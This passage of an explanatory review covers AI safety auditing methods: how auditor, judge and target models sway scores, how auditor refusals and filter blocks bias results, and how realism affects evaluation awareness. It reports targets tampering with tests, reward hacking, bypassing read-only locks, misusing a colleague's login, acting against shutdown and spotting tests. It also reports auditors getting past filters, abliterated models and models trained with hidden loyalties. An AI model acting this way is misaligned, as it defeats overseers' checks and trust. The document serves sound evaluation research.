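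The reward hacking result is harder to interpret because both targets scored close to 1, the lowest possible score, with GPT-5.6 as the auditor. Targets that would behave differently under more pressure can look identical at that end of the scale. For this reason, Slater and colleagues use a statistical model that treats scores as ordered labels for a hidden tendency. The same change in that tendency can move a score by several points in the middle of the scale but hardly at all near the ends. Some apparent interactions disappear when a researcher allows for this. The sycophancy interaction would not, provided Grok's fall is real, because stretching the scale cannot turn a rise for one target and a fall for the other into the same shift for both.

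These four combinations do not show why the gap changed, because the auditors differed in developer, reasoning setting and writing style, and one of them was auditing itself. When Grok audited itself, it got its lowest sycophancy score but its highest reward hacking score, so the figures do not suggest that it was consistently lenient or harsh toward itself. The auditors could not be compared on a third behavior, compliance with harmful requests, because GPT-5.6's provider blocked the audits. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models in a pilot before settling on one.

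### SimpleAudit and the strength of the auditor

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, varied all three roles. They built SimpleAudit, an open-source tool for organizations that need to compare models in a language or field without a safety benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot. Its auditor writes only the user's messages and has no simulated tools. The judge rates the severity of each conversation on a five-step scale, and the tool converts that rating to a score from 0 to 100. Higher scores are better, unlike in Petri.

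The researchers arranged their models by size, measured in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Size | Model | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| XS | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | Target, auditor, judge |
| S | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Target, auditor, judge |
| M | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Target, auditor, judge |
| L | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | Auditor, judge |
| XL | GPT-5, size not given | Auditor, judge (second stage only) |

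Each target was tested as both the ordinary, safety-trained model and an "abliterated" copy, made by finding and removing the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal. The copy should be about as capable as the original but much more willing to help with any request. All targets went through the same eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law, ten times for each combination of models. The researchers never paired a target with an auditor or judge smaller than itself, so only the XS target was tested with all four Qwen auditors.

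The tool's scores distinguished the two versions. With L as both auditor and judge, a randomly chosen run of a safe target outscored a run of its abliterated copy with a probability of 0.98 to 1.00, depending on size. With M in one or both roles, the probability was at least 0.89.

For a safe target, a single run's score on a scenario typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, while the average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. The researchers take this as evidence that ten runs are enough, but the second figure had to be small because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. The typical error of a ten-run average is probably nearer 3 points for each scenario, and these errors partly cancel across the eight scenarios.

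To compare the three roles, the researchers calculated a partial η² (eta squared) for each. It starts from the sum of squares, written SS, which measures how much of the variation in scores a factor accounts for:

partial η² = SS(factor) / (SS(factor) + SS(residual)).

| Factor | Qwen models only (95% interval) | With GPT-5 added as auditor and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.62) | 0.46 |
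| Auditor | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.39) | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 (0.18 to 0.34) | 0.18 |

The first column adds up to more than 1 because each fraction leaves the other two factors out of its denominator. If the residual variation is set at 100 units, the target corresponds to about 107 units, the auditor to 40 and the judge to 33. The auditor's 0.28 is 40 divided by 140, but its share of all 280 units is only about 14%, rising to about 24% when GPT-5 is included. These shares are approximate because the design was unbalanced, but they show more directly how much of the variation comes from the auditor. The auditor accounted for a little over a third as much variation as the target among the Qwen models, and about three quarters as much with GPT-5 included.

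Target identity was the largest factor in both analyses, and Gautam and colleagues treat this as a condition for trusting the tool. The choice of models contributed to this result, because half of the targets had been deliberately modified not to refuse, which guarantees large differences between targets. When the researchers analyzed only the safe targets, the auditor's partial η² was 0.73 and the target's was 0.86, with slightly overlapping intervals. This safe-only result is the one that applies to an organization choosing between ordinary models.

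Their calculation also has no interaction term. It assumes that each auditor shifts all targets' scores equally, and it counts any departure from this in the residual, along with chance variation. That assumption looks wrong here. A stronger auditor lowered the scores of safe targets, but abliterated targets already scored near the bottom, so their scores could not fall much. This interaction may be one reason the auditor's figure rose so much when the abliterated models were left out.

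Judges also disagreed, but in a way that does less harm to comparisons. Gautam and colleagues counted how often a local judge gave a mild verdict to a failure that GPT-5 had rated as critical or high. The XS judge did so 44% of the time and the M and L judges about 10%, compared with 4% when GPT-5 judged the same transcripts again. Most disagreements among the better judges were by a single step on the scale. If one judge is a step harsher with every target, the difference cancels when that judge's scores are compared across targets. Most of the disagreement probably cancels in this way, but the researchers did not measure how much of it was constant.

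The choice of auditor affected how well the scores distinguished the targets. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between the safe targets' scores almost disappeared. The L auditor caused the same problem to a lesser degree. When M was the judge, replacing the M auditor with L reduced the probability that the XS target would outscore its abliterated copy from 0.97 to 0.89. Targets are hard to tell apart when the auditor is so strong that they all fail or so weak that they all pass. Gautam and colleagues advise matching the auditor's ability to that of the targets.

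Alternatively, if GPT-5 could draw bad behavior from every safe target, those targets may be about equally unsafe against a capable and persistent user, and the weaker auditors may have found differences only in how the targets handle mild pressure. In that case, GPT-5 measured something else rather than erasing those differences. Which auditor is better then depends on who will use the model, and there may be no single true gap between two targets that all auditors should find.

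The study provides more evidence about the effect of an auditor's strength than about that of its family. All the local auditors and all the targets were Qwen3.5 models of different sizes, so every local audit was within one family. GPT-5 came from another developer but was also the strongest model, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of family and strength.

Petri did better on the same test, at least on its score for "concerning" behavior. Neither the auditor nor the judge had a partial η² above 0.16 in any analysis of that score, and the target was always the largest factor. On the score for "admirable" behavior, the judge had a larger effect (0.26) than the target (0.20), and the auditor had almost none. But the Petri test included only the M and L auditors, which are neighboring sizes, and left out the weak and very strong auditors that had made the most difference in SimpleAudit.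 Gautam and colleagues warn against using this test to rank the tools.

They also used SimpleAudit for the kind of choice it was designed for, comparing two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored higher by 14.2 points at 4 billion parameters, 7.0 at 12 billion and 6.0 at 27 billion. The gap was only 0.8 at 1 billion, but both models scored below 5 out of 100, which left little room for a gap. The L model was both auditor and judge throughout. Its main effects cancel in these comparisons, but nobody ran a second auditor to check whether a six-point lead would hold. The researchers therefore limit their claim to that auditor, judge and set of scenarios.

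Changing the scenarios can matter even more than changing the auditor. In a separate comparison, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model led the Gemma model of the same size by about 6 points on Norwegian scenarios and 60 on English ones. Language may not be the only cause of this difference, because the two sets covered different subjects and the judge was a Qwen model.

### Simulated customers

More evidence comes from tests of customer-service agents, in which a language model plays the customer. These tests measure whether the agent completes a task, such as changing an order, not whether it misbehaves. The simulated customer also has a detailed script and isn't trying to provoke the agent. But a program can usually check the result against the shop's database, so the score doesn't depend on a judge that could make errors.

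*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven different models play the customer in 375 tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the customer model, and from 64% to 92% on the airline tasks alone. Each customer model attempted each task only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a spread this wide.

Some of the spread came from customers who gave up early or abandoned their goal. In those conversations the agent's success rate was about 52 percentage points lower on average, and the benchmark counted this against the agent. A much more common mistake was for customers to give their name and phone number before the agent asked, contrary to their instructions. This made the test easier, and successful agents made about one fewer tool call per conversation, but it had little effect on the score.

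Large differences between questioners are common but not inevitable. The effect was smaller for an older agent, GPT-4o, which Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested with four simulated customers in *Lost in Simulation*. Its success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results with the same customer varied by about 3 points between runs, so the two extremes probably differ but the customers in between may not. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent's scores on two measures of task completion barely changed when a different model played the user, with standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points.

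Simulated users can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users differed less from each other than the people did, offered more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. In the score formula, a habit that all the questioners share is part of μ, so averaging over more questioners would not remove it.

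One experiment outside customer service changed the auditor and judge separately. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) tested whether a small Qwen model would encourage self-harm, using Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each as auditor and as judge. Scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more of the behavior.

| Auditor | Gemma as judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 99.5 | 96.0 |
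| Sonnet | 97.7 | 89.6 |

Replacing Gemma with Sonnet as the auditor changed the score by 1.8 points under one judge and 6.4 under the other. The auditor's effect therefore varied with the judge, which is the AJ interaction term in the formula. The differences are small, and Skapars and Manino call the results stable, but they had steered the target's output toward the behavior, so the scores were close to 100 and had little room to differ.

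Jain and Sandhu, Seshadri and colleagues, *AppWorld-UL*, and Skapars and Manino each tested only one target in these comparisons. Their results can show that the questioner affects a score, but not whether the effect is larger for some targets than for others. Jain and Sandhu list testing a second agent as future work.

### Whether a ranking survives a change of auditor

The largest relevant comparison suggests that rankings hold up fairly well when the auditor changes. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested 25 customer-service agents, built from 14 models, first with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer and then with GPT-5.4. In a smaller experiment with one agent model in 12 configurations, this switch lowered average success from 32% to 21%. But a judge's ranking of the 25 agents matched their verified success almost equally well with either customer, with rank correlations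 of 0.94 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflects the agents' quality rather than an affinity between related models. This is reasonable, but the correlations test it only indirectly. Each correlation compares the judge's scores with verified success in conversations with the same customer. If a customer caused one agent to fail more often, both its verified success and its score from the judge would drop, and the correlation could stay high even though the ranking had changed.

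The agents also differed widely, with success rates from 28% to 87% in the original runs. An auditor-target interaction of a few points cannot change the order of two agents that are 40 points apart. Among the 11 best agents, the correlation with GPT-5.4 as the customer was only 0.51. When two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, the judge preferred the less successful one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for wider gaps. The judge made those errors, but an auditor-target interaction could reorder close pairs just as easily. These pairs matter most to a developer comparing a new model with the previous version.

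An interaction can reorder targets if it is large enough. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) created one deliberately by making a simulated user give more favorable feedback to one selected agent, which shifted the agents' scores and ranks. Three existing sets of quality checks for simulated users failed to detect the favoritism. They were designed to assess qualities such as whether a simulated user sounded human or followed its instructions, and a user can pass such checks while treating agents unequally.

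Ordinary auditors may never be as biased as one that researchers have deliberately altered. In Slater and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek was the more sycophantic target under both auditors, and neither auditor clearly separated the targets on reward hacking. Replacing the auditor changed the size of a gap but did not reverse it. Together with the evidence from GAUGE and SimpleAudit, this makes it reasonable to trust one auditor's ranking when the targets' scores are far apart, but much less so when they are close. Two targets under two auditors is too small a sample to show how often reversals happen.

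Absolute scores are less reliable than rankings because the auditor's main effect, which shifts every model's score by the same amount, cancels only when models are compared. If a company had rejected any model that averaged above 3 for reward hacking, DeepSeek and Grok would both have passed with GPT-5.6 as the auditor and both failed with Grok as the auditor.

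## When the auditor refuses to ask

Scores from two auditors are comparable only if both auditors carried out the test. If an auditor's safety training or its provider's filter prevents this, the researcher has either no conversation to score or one in which the auditor never made the request the test called for.

### Refusals, blocks and softened requests

Suppose a seed instruction tells the auditor to play a former employee who wants help breaking into a company's network. In an open refusal, the auditor writes that it won't play the part. Researchers can find most open refusals by searching the auditor's messages for phrases such as "I cannot" and by looking for conversations that ended after a turn or two. They should do this before scoring, because simple testing software sends whatever the auditor writes straight to the target. A target that receives an apology instead of a harmful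 request will give a polite reply, and the judge will find nothing wrong with it.

A filter block comes from the provider, the company that runs the model. Providers use classifiers to check the text going into and out of a model, and these classifiers can stop a reply halfway. A block usually shows up as an error or warning from the provider's server, which may not appear in the transcript, so researchers need to keep the raw logs.

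Ordinary faults can look like blocks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which ran AI attackers against the same system 400 times, warns that a session cut short by an overloaded server is easy to mistake for a safety mechanism. Retrying helps to tell them apart, because a filter that blocked the content will probably block it again. In one of Slater and colleagues' follow-up experiments, 20 of 720 judgments had no readable answer, and resending those requests recovered 19 of them.

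According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a filter can either end a conversation or pass it to a less capable model. Fable 5.1 is the version for general use, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a target with its filters on, Claude Opus 4.8 took over in cybersecurity cases and Claude Opus 5 in cases involving biology or AI research. If Fable 5.1 were the auditor, one model could start an audit and another finish it, and researchers would need a record of which model wrote each message to notice the change. They should also record the date, because providers revise their filters. After releasing the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed one of its filters to trigger a fallback to an Opus model.

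Softening is harder to spot because the audit looks complete. The auditor plays the former employee but asks only how companies protect their networks, or drops the subject after the target's first objection. Searching the log for apologies or errors would not reveal this. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a similar problem with political censorship by language models. Some models never refused a question but steered their answers heavily, so tests that counted refusals missed the main form of censorship. Those models were answering questions, but an auditor could hold back in the same way when asking them.

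To detect softening, a researcher can compare each seed instruction with what the auditor requested. Another model can do most of this reading, but people should check a sample, because in the censorship study AI judges reported political framing two to three times as often as human readers did. Softening can also look like a lack of skill. To tell them apart, a researcher can give the auditor a harmless scenario that calls for the same persistence, such as demanding a refund against a shop's policy. An auditor that argues for ten turns about a refund but gives up on the break-in after one is probably holding back.

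Blocks and refusals count differently for the target than for the auditor. A block on the auditor is missing data because it gives no information about the target. But people use a commercial chatbot's model and filters together, so blocking a harmful request is a success for the product. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index, therefore tests commercial models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety filters, because a determined attacker could do the same.

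### How often auditors refuse

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained small models by having each one play both attacker and defender. As the attacker, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 25.27% of the time, while Qwen models of three sizes refused less than 0.11% of the time. The study suggests that safety training carried over to the attacking role because the same model played both roles, but it attributes the high rate to Llama itself, since the Qwen models went through the same procedure.

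The training made Llama safer despite its refusals, since a model can learn from whatever attacks it gets. But a measurement must include every kind of attack it is meant to cover.

How researchers describe the task also affects whether a model refuses it. In the 400 attack runs, they told Claude Sonnet, Gemini Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and an open-weight Qwen model that the task was authorized penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Any model that refused complied after at most one reminder of that permission. This result concerns the models' own willingness, and a reminder may be less effective against a provider's filter.

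Filters may now be a larger obstacle than the models' own refusals. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, outside testers found that some earlier models refused to help with AI safety research, but Mythos Preview almost never did. By September, Anthropic was warning that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters would still block some benign work and were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. This is only one developer's experience, and asking a model to help with safety research is a milder request than asking it to play a criminal.

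### What the missing conversations could contain

Suppose an auditor refuses 30 of a test's 100 scenarios, and the target misbehaves in 7 of the other 70. A researcher who counts refusals as passes will report a failure rate of 7%, while one who drops them will report 10%. Both figures rest on a guess about how the target would have behaved in the 30 refused scenarios.

| If the target would have failed | True failure rate |
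|---|---|
| None of the 30 | 7% |
| 3 of the 30, the same rate as in the completed scenarios | 10% |
| 15 of the 30 | 22% |
| All 30 | 37% |

The data alone cannot narrow this range. If r is the share of scenarios that the auditor refuses, p the failure rate in the completed ones and q the unknown failure rate in the refused ones, then

true failure rate = (1 − r)p + rq.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the true rate lies between (1 − r)p and (1 − r)p + r. This range is r wide, or 30 percentage points here, and it would be just as wide with 10,000 scenarios if the auditor still refused 30% of them. It would be 25 points wide for an auditor that refused as often as Llama did in the attacking role, and about a tenth of a point wide for one that refused as rarely as the Qwen models did.

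Auditors mostly refuse scenarios that look dangerous, so dropping the refusals does more harm than it would if they were random. The 70 completed conversations might be about flattery and refund limits, and the 30 missing ones about malware and weapons. The 10% figure would then be a fair estimate only for the milder scenarios, and the researcher would have almost no evidence about the ones where a failure could do the most damage.

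It is less clear whether the overall rate would be too high or too low. The target's developer has probably trained it to refuse the same blatant requests that the auditor won't write, so the target may do better on the missing scenarios than on the others. In that case, 10% is too high. A target with little safety training would probably do worse on them, and 10% would be too low.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between targets, even when the auditor refuses the same scenarios for both. Two targets might each fail 7 of the 70 scenarios the auditor completed. If one would have failed none of the 30 it refused and the other would have failed 20, their true failure rates are 7% and 27%, but their reported scores are identical.

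Refusals by the auditor partway through a conversation can cause a worse bias. The auditor has to read each of the target's replies before it continues. If the target declines to help with the break-in, the conversation stays fairly harmless and the audit finishes. If the target starts giving instructions, they may set off the filter of the auditor's provider and cut the audit short. The missing conversations would then be mostly failures, and a target could look safer because it gave more harmful help. Researchers can check for this by reading the target's last reply before each cut-off, and they can score the unfinished transcripts instead of discarding them.

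### A blocked auditor and a reluctant judge

Slater and colleagues ran into both problems. They had planned to have GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 test two targets for harmful compliance, in which a coding agent follows harmful instructions mixed in with ordinary tasks. The provider refused the calls to GPT-5.6 as "flagged for possible cybersecurity risk". It did so when the auditor had no extra material and when it had transcripts from a related benchmark, but not when it had a real codebase to draw on. The researchers suspect that the codebase let GPT-5.6 skip a reasoning step that had triggered the filter.

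The researchers excluded all of GPT-5.6's harmful-compliance audits from the analysis, including the ones that had worked. This was safer than treating the blocked audits as passes. The judges might have scored an empty audit as they did the failed sycophancy audit, which would have given DeepSeek a 1 for harmful compliance under GPT-5.6, compared with its average of 7.7 under Grok. But the exclusion left the harmful-compliance findings dependent on a single auditor, Grok, which was also one of the two targets.

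In the codebase audits that did run, GPT-5.6 and Grok disagreed sharply about DeepSeek's harmful compliance. One auditor may have softened its audit, or the two may differ in skill, and only the transcripts could help to distinguish these explanations.

Judges can also refuse to score transcripts. Slater and colleagues began with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused so many that they replaced it with a panel of three open models, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. Judges are likely to refuse the transcripts with the most harmful content, which are often the ones in which the target failed. Suppose a target misbehaves in 20 of 100 conversations, and the judge refuses to score 10 of those 20 but scores the rest. The reported failure rate will be 10 out of 90, or 11%, instead of 20%.

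A judge's refusal is easier to repair than an auditor's because the transcript still exists and another judge can read it. The replacement should score every transcript, as the panel did. If it scored only those the first judge refused, the most harmful conversations would be scored by a different standard from the rest. The three open models agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 where 1 is perfect agreement, so a different judge could still have given somewhat different scores.

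### What each remedy changes

Developers can use helpful-only models as auditors. Until April 2026, Anthropic had always used a version of an earlier model with reduced safeguards as its auditor. For Claude Mythos Preview, it ran the audit twice, once with a helpful-only Claude Opus 4.6 as auditor and judge and once with Mythos Preview itself in both roles. The two audits differed in their detailed findings but showed the same overall trends. No measure showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an earlier model under one auditor and significantly better under the other.

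This is good evidence that Anthropic's rankings of its own models hold with either of those two testers. It does not show how much refusals matter, because the auditors also differed in ability. Anthropic found Mythos Preview far more effective at drawing out concerning behavior. The September audit by Mythos 5 and its helpful-only version was better suited to measuring the effect of refusals, but the published charts average the two auditors' scores. Separate scores would show how much of the result depended on Mythos 5's safety training.

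Helpful-only models can also help create the models that auditors investigate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellows program, built 56 models with hidden bad habits for auditors to find. A helpful-only Claude Sonnet acted out those habits, such as secret political loyalties, in conversations that the researchers used to train some of the models. An ordinary Claude Haiku 4.5 later investigated the models as the auditor. Looking for an odd habit requires fewer harmful requests than testing whether a model will help with a crime, so some audits can probably do without an unrestricted auditor.

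An outside researcher can choose a less restricted commercial model instead. Slater and colleagues picked Grok 4.5 partly because it had fewer guardrails. The new auditor fills in the missing conversations, but it comes from another developer and differs in training, style and skill. If it runs only the scenarios the first auditor refused, the mild and harmful scenarios will have different auditors, which could explain any difference in the target's behavior between them.

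Researchers can run open-weight models on their own computers, which avoids the provider's filter and lets them keep the same version between audits. According to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), some cybersecurity researchers have already left American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. But an open model may still refuse or soften its requests because of its own training, as Llama's refusals show. Removing the refusals, as Gautam and colleagues did with their targets, may also change how the model writes. And a weaker open model may be a worse auditor than the commercial one it replaces.

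Trusted-access programs give vetted users the model they wanted, with fewer filters. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 this way, with one program for the life sciences and another planned for cybersecurity. Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, moving from Fable to Mythos should reduce blocks by filters but not refusals the model learned in training. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer complains that applicants to Anthropic's cybersecurity program must wait several working days, show identity papers and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

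Rewriting the seed instruction keeps the same auditor but changes the test. Providing a codebase got GPT-5.6 past the filter, so it might seem sensible to provide one in every harmful-compliance audit. But in the audits by Grok, which nobody had blocked, the codebase also changed the scores:

| Target, with Grok as auditor | No codebase | With codebase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 7.73 | 7.80 | +0.07 |
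| Grok | 6.47 | 3.83 | −2.64 |

The gap between the targets grew from about 1.3 points to 4.0. Based on the published intervals, the margin of error on this 2.7-point change is about 2.2 points, so the change is probably not due to chance, though the evidence isn't strong. A researcher who added the codebase only to avoid refusals would have reported a much larger difference between the two targets.

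When Anthropic revised Petri's seeds to make the scenarios more realistic, opportunities for bad behavior became less obvious and came later in the conversation. Several targets took less unprompted action as a result, apparently because some of them never detected the opportunity. Rewriting a seed so that an auditor will accept it may also lower an unchanged target's score if the harmful part becomes milder or better hidden.

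Outside researchers have to choose among these substitutes, while a developer can use a helpful-only version of its best model. Developers also control who can test their new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that even UK AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. Slater and colleagues agree that companies should limit access to unrestricted models, because people could misuse them, but expect the limits to become a growing problem for independent researchers. Outsiders' audits are likely to have the most gaps in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, where filters are strictest. If their results differ from the developer's there, the cause may be that the two sides had access to different auditors.

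## How skillfully and how believably the auditor asks

An auditor that accepts its role may still fail to give the target a real opportunity to misbehave, or write so clumsily that the target recognizes a test. Fixing one problem often worsens the other, because the simplest way to give the target a chance to misbehave is to make that chance obvious.

### Opportunity and pressure

Some faults appear only when the questioner responds to what the target has just said. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared fixed test conversations with questioners that learn from the target's replies. One task tested whether targets would retract a correct answer when the user objected. A February 2024 benchmark used fixed conversations to test this, and models released within a year got near-perfect scores. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train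 a language model to write the user's messages, rewarding it when the target retracted a correct answer. Within a few thousand queries, questioners of this kind succeeded in 45% of attempts on this task, 19% on a task about remembering earlier details, and 77% when trying to get harmful help.

The newer models still had the fault, but the fixed questions no longer triggered it. Because the questioner practiced on the target, the 45% measures how easily a determined questioner can find the fault. Ordinary users would probably run into it less often.

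A Petri auditor can use extra turns to try more approaches, though it doesn't retrain for each target. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, let a Claude Sonnet 4.6 auditor run for 235 turns instead of 30, typically over five to nine branches. For all three targets, the worst branch scored higher for concerning behavior than an ordinary audit. Some of that increase comes from selecting the worst branch, since the worst of nine attempts will usually look worse than a single attempt. But an auditor that uses Petri's rollback feature well gets the same advantage.

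An auditor can also fail to give the target an opportunity to misbehave. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether a coding agent whose own login had failed would use a colleague's. In several audits, the target never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, and the auditor, which was instructed to observe rather than provoke, didn't push it to. The judge found misuse in 1 to 6 of 100 audits, depending on the target, but some of the audits without misuse are not evidence of the target's restraint.

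The way a scenario states its rules can matter just as much. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the target had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. All three targets got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. This was hard to interpret, because the lock might have been a mistake that the user would want fixed. When the researchers added a project rule against changing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 audits, a difference that the first version had not revealed. Lim and Neo wrote that rule themselves, but in an ordinary Petri audit the auditor writes the system message and may not include one.

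Pressure from the auditor can also make the result ambiguous. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied coding assistants that tamper with tests instead of fixing the code. They told their judge not to count tampering if the user had said something like "do whatever it takes", since the user might have been willing to accept tampering. A pushy auditor could therefore raise a target's score under a judge that counts such cases and lower it under one that excludes them. Removing the pressure can also remove most of the behavior. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing.

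### Cues that reveal a test

The cues that lead a model to recognize a test, known as evaluation awareness, are the counterpart of Orne's demand characteristics. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two sources. Task-driven cues come from the subject of the scenario, such as an assistant with unusual authority, access to secrets and conflicting goals. Environment-driven cues come from a poor simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly, tools that return inconsistent results or bait left in plain sight.

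An auditor can remove environment-driven cues without changing the purpose of the test, but removing task-driven cues may remove the situation the researcher wants to study. The case study argues that task-driven suspicion does little harm if the same tasks are equally common in real use, because the target would be just as suspicious there. Kissane and colleagues found some support for this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shown pairs of real conversations and had to pick which one was a test, it tended to pick those with harmful requests. But many audits stage rare, high-stakes situations, and researchers have few real examples to compare them with.

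The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often the target mentions that it may be in a test. This misses any suspicion the target doesn't express, so it gives a minimum. A second measure, the realism win rate, uses a judge model that compares an audit transcript with each of a few dozen transcripts from real use and decides which of the two looks more realistic. The win rate is the share of comparisons the audit wins. If the judge could not tell audits from real use, the rate would be about 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues expect this measure to be closer to a maximum for evaluation awareness, because the judge has been told to look for a test.

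The win rate depends heavily on which model judges. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 was the auditor and each target model judged the realism of its own audits. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three targets, judged the audit more realistic than a real conversation in 66% of comparisons, Sonnet 4.6 in 12% and Opus 4.7 in 3%. A strong target may therefore recognize a test that convinces a weak one. If recognizing a test improves a target's behavior, a clumsy auditor will raise stronger targets' measured behavior more than weaker targets', which is an auditor-target interaction.

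Auditors differ in believability too. On three harmless coding tasks, Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the reward hacking audits by Slater and colleagues, the judges rated the realism of GPT-5.6's scenarios at an average of 8.3 and 8.6 out of 10 for the two targets, and Grok's at 6.3 and 6.8. Grok also drew out more cheating, which could be because it tempted the targets more effectively or because its settings were less believable.

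### Making audits more believable

For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic combined its rewritten seed instructions with a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and flags implausible ones for rewriting. On Claude models, the classifier alone cut evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7% and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% cut would take a target from voicing suspicion in 20% of audits to doing so in about 10.5%. Most kinds of misbehavior stayed at similar levels, but some targets took less unprompted action, apparently because they missed the better-hidden opportunities, which made the more believable test a weaker one for them.

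Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real materials, including system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In their five scenarios, a coding assistant had to make a failing test pass without changing the test, which no honest solution could satisfy. Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and target, with ten audits per scenario. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. With only 50 audits per condition, the study could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points. An older target, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the margins of error were wide.

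The real materials mainly made the audits look less "too clean", a common reason the judge had given for spotting them. They also caused slightly more inconsistent tool results, probably because the auditor had more details to keep track of. They barely helped with a scenario in which the target could prevent its own shutdown, because the task itself revealed that it was a test. Rewriting the seed for that scenario raised the win rate from near zero to 15.0%, and adding the materials brought it only to 19.3%.

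Ahlqvist and colleagues developed two further methods. In critique refinement, a copy of the target criticizes each message the auditor drafts and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the message, and the copy picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of revision before a knockout contest between them. The other method, DISH, runs the target inside the software that real coding agents use, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results.

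The table shows realism win rates for both methods. The researchers tested critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and DISH on 24 coding scenarios, half of them rephrased versions of the others.

| Target | Standard Petri, varied scenarios | Critique refinement | Change in concerning behavior with critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding scenarios | DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Up | 9% | 21% |
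| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Up | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Down | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Up | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement also made the targets less likely to mention being tested, while DISH made little difference. Only two of the DISH improvements, for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were statistically significant. Combining the two methods gave the highest win rate on every target, but the rate for GPT-5.5 was still only 9%. A model asked to look for these audits can still recognize most of them easily.

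The column on concerning behavior matters most for comparing targets. Critique refinement made every target's audits longer, more gradual and less blatant, which made Sonnet 4.6 look worse and GPT-5.5 look better. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blatant requests but often went along with harm hidden in routine work. Many of GPT-5.5's bad scores had come from drastic actions that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, and the realistic audits no longer provoked such actions.

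This result does not isolate the effect of believability, because the auditor's requests also sometimes drifted from the seed instruction. The drift was greatest with GPT-5.5, where a score for staying on the assigned subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. The cause was GPT-5.5's advice as the critic. Its critiques kept the seed's specific goal in view 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and the audits stayed closer to the seed when Opus 4.8 was the critic instead. Drift doesn't fully explain the result, since GPT-5.5's scores for concerning behavior also fell in the audits that stayed on the subject.

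Critique refinement is expensive, so Ahlqvist and colleagues compared it with the 235-turn audits, which cost a broadly similar amount. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the most realistic branch of the long audits had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. But the worst branch of the long audits drew out more concerning behavior, so a researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between a more persistent auditor and a more believable one.

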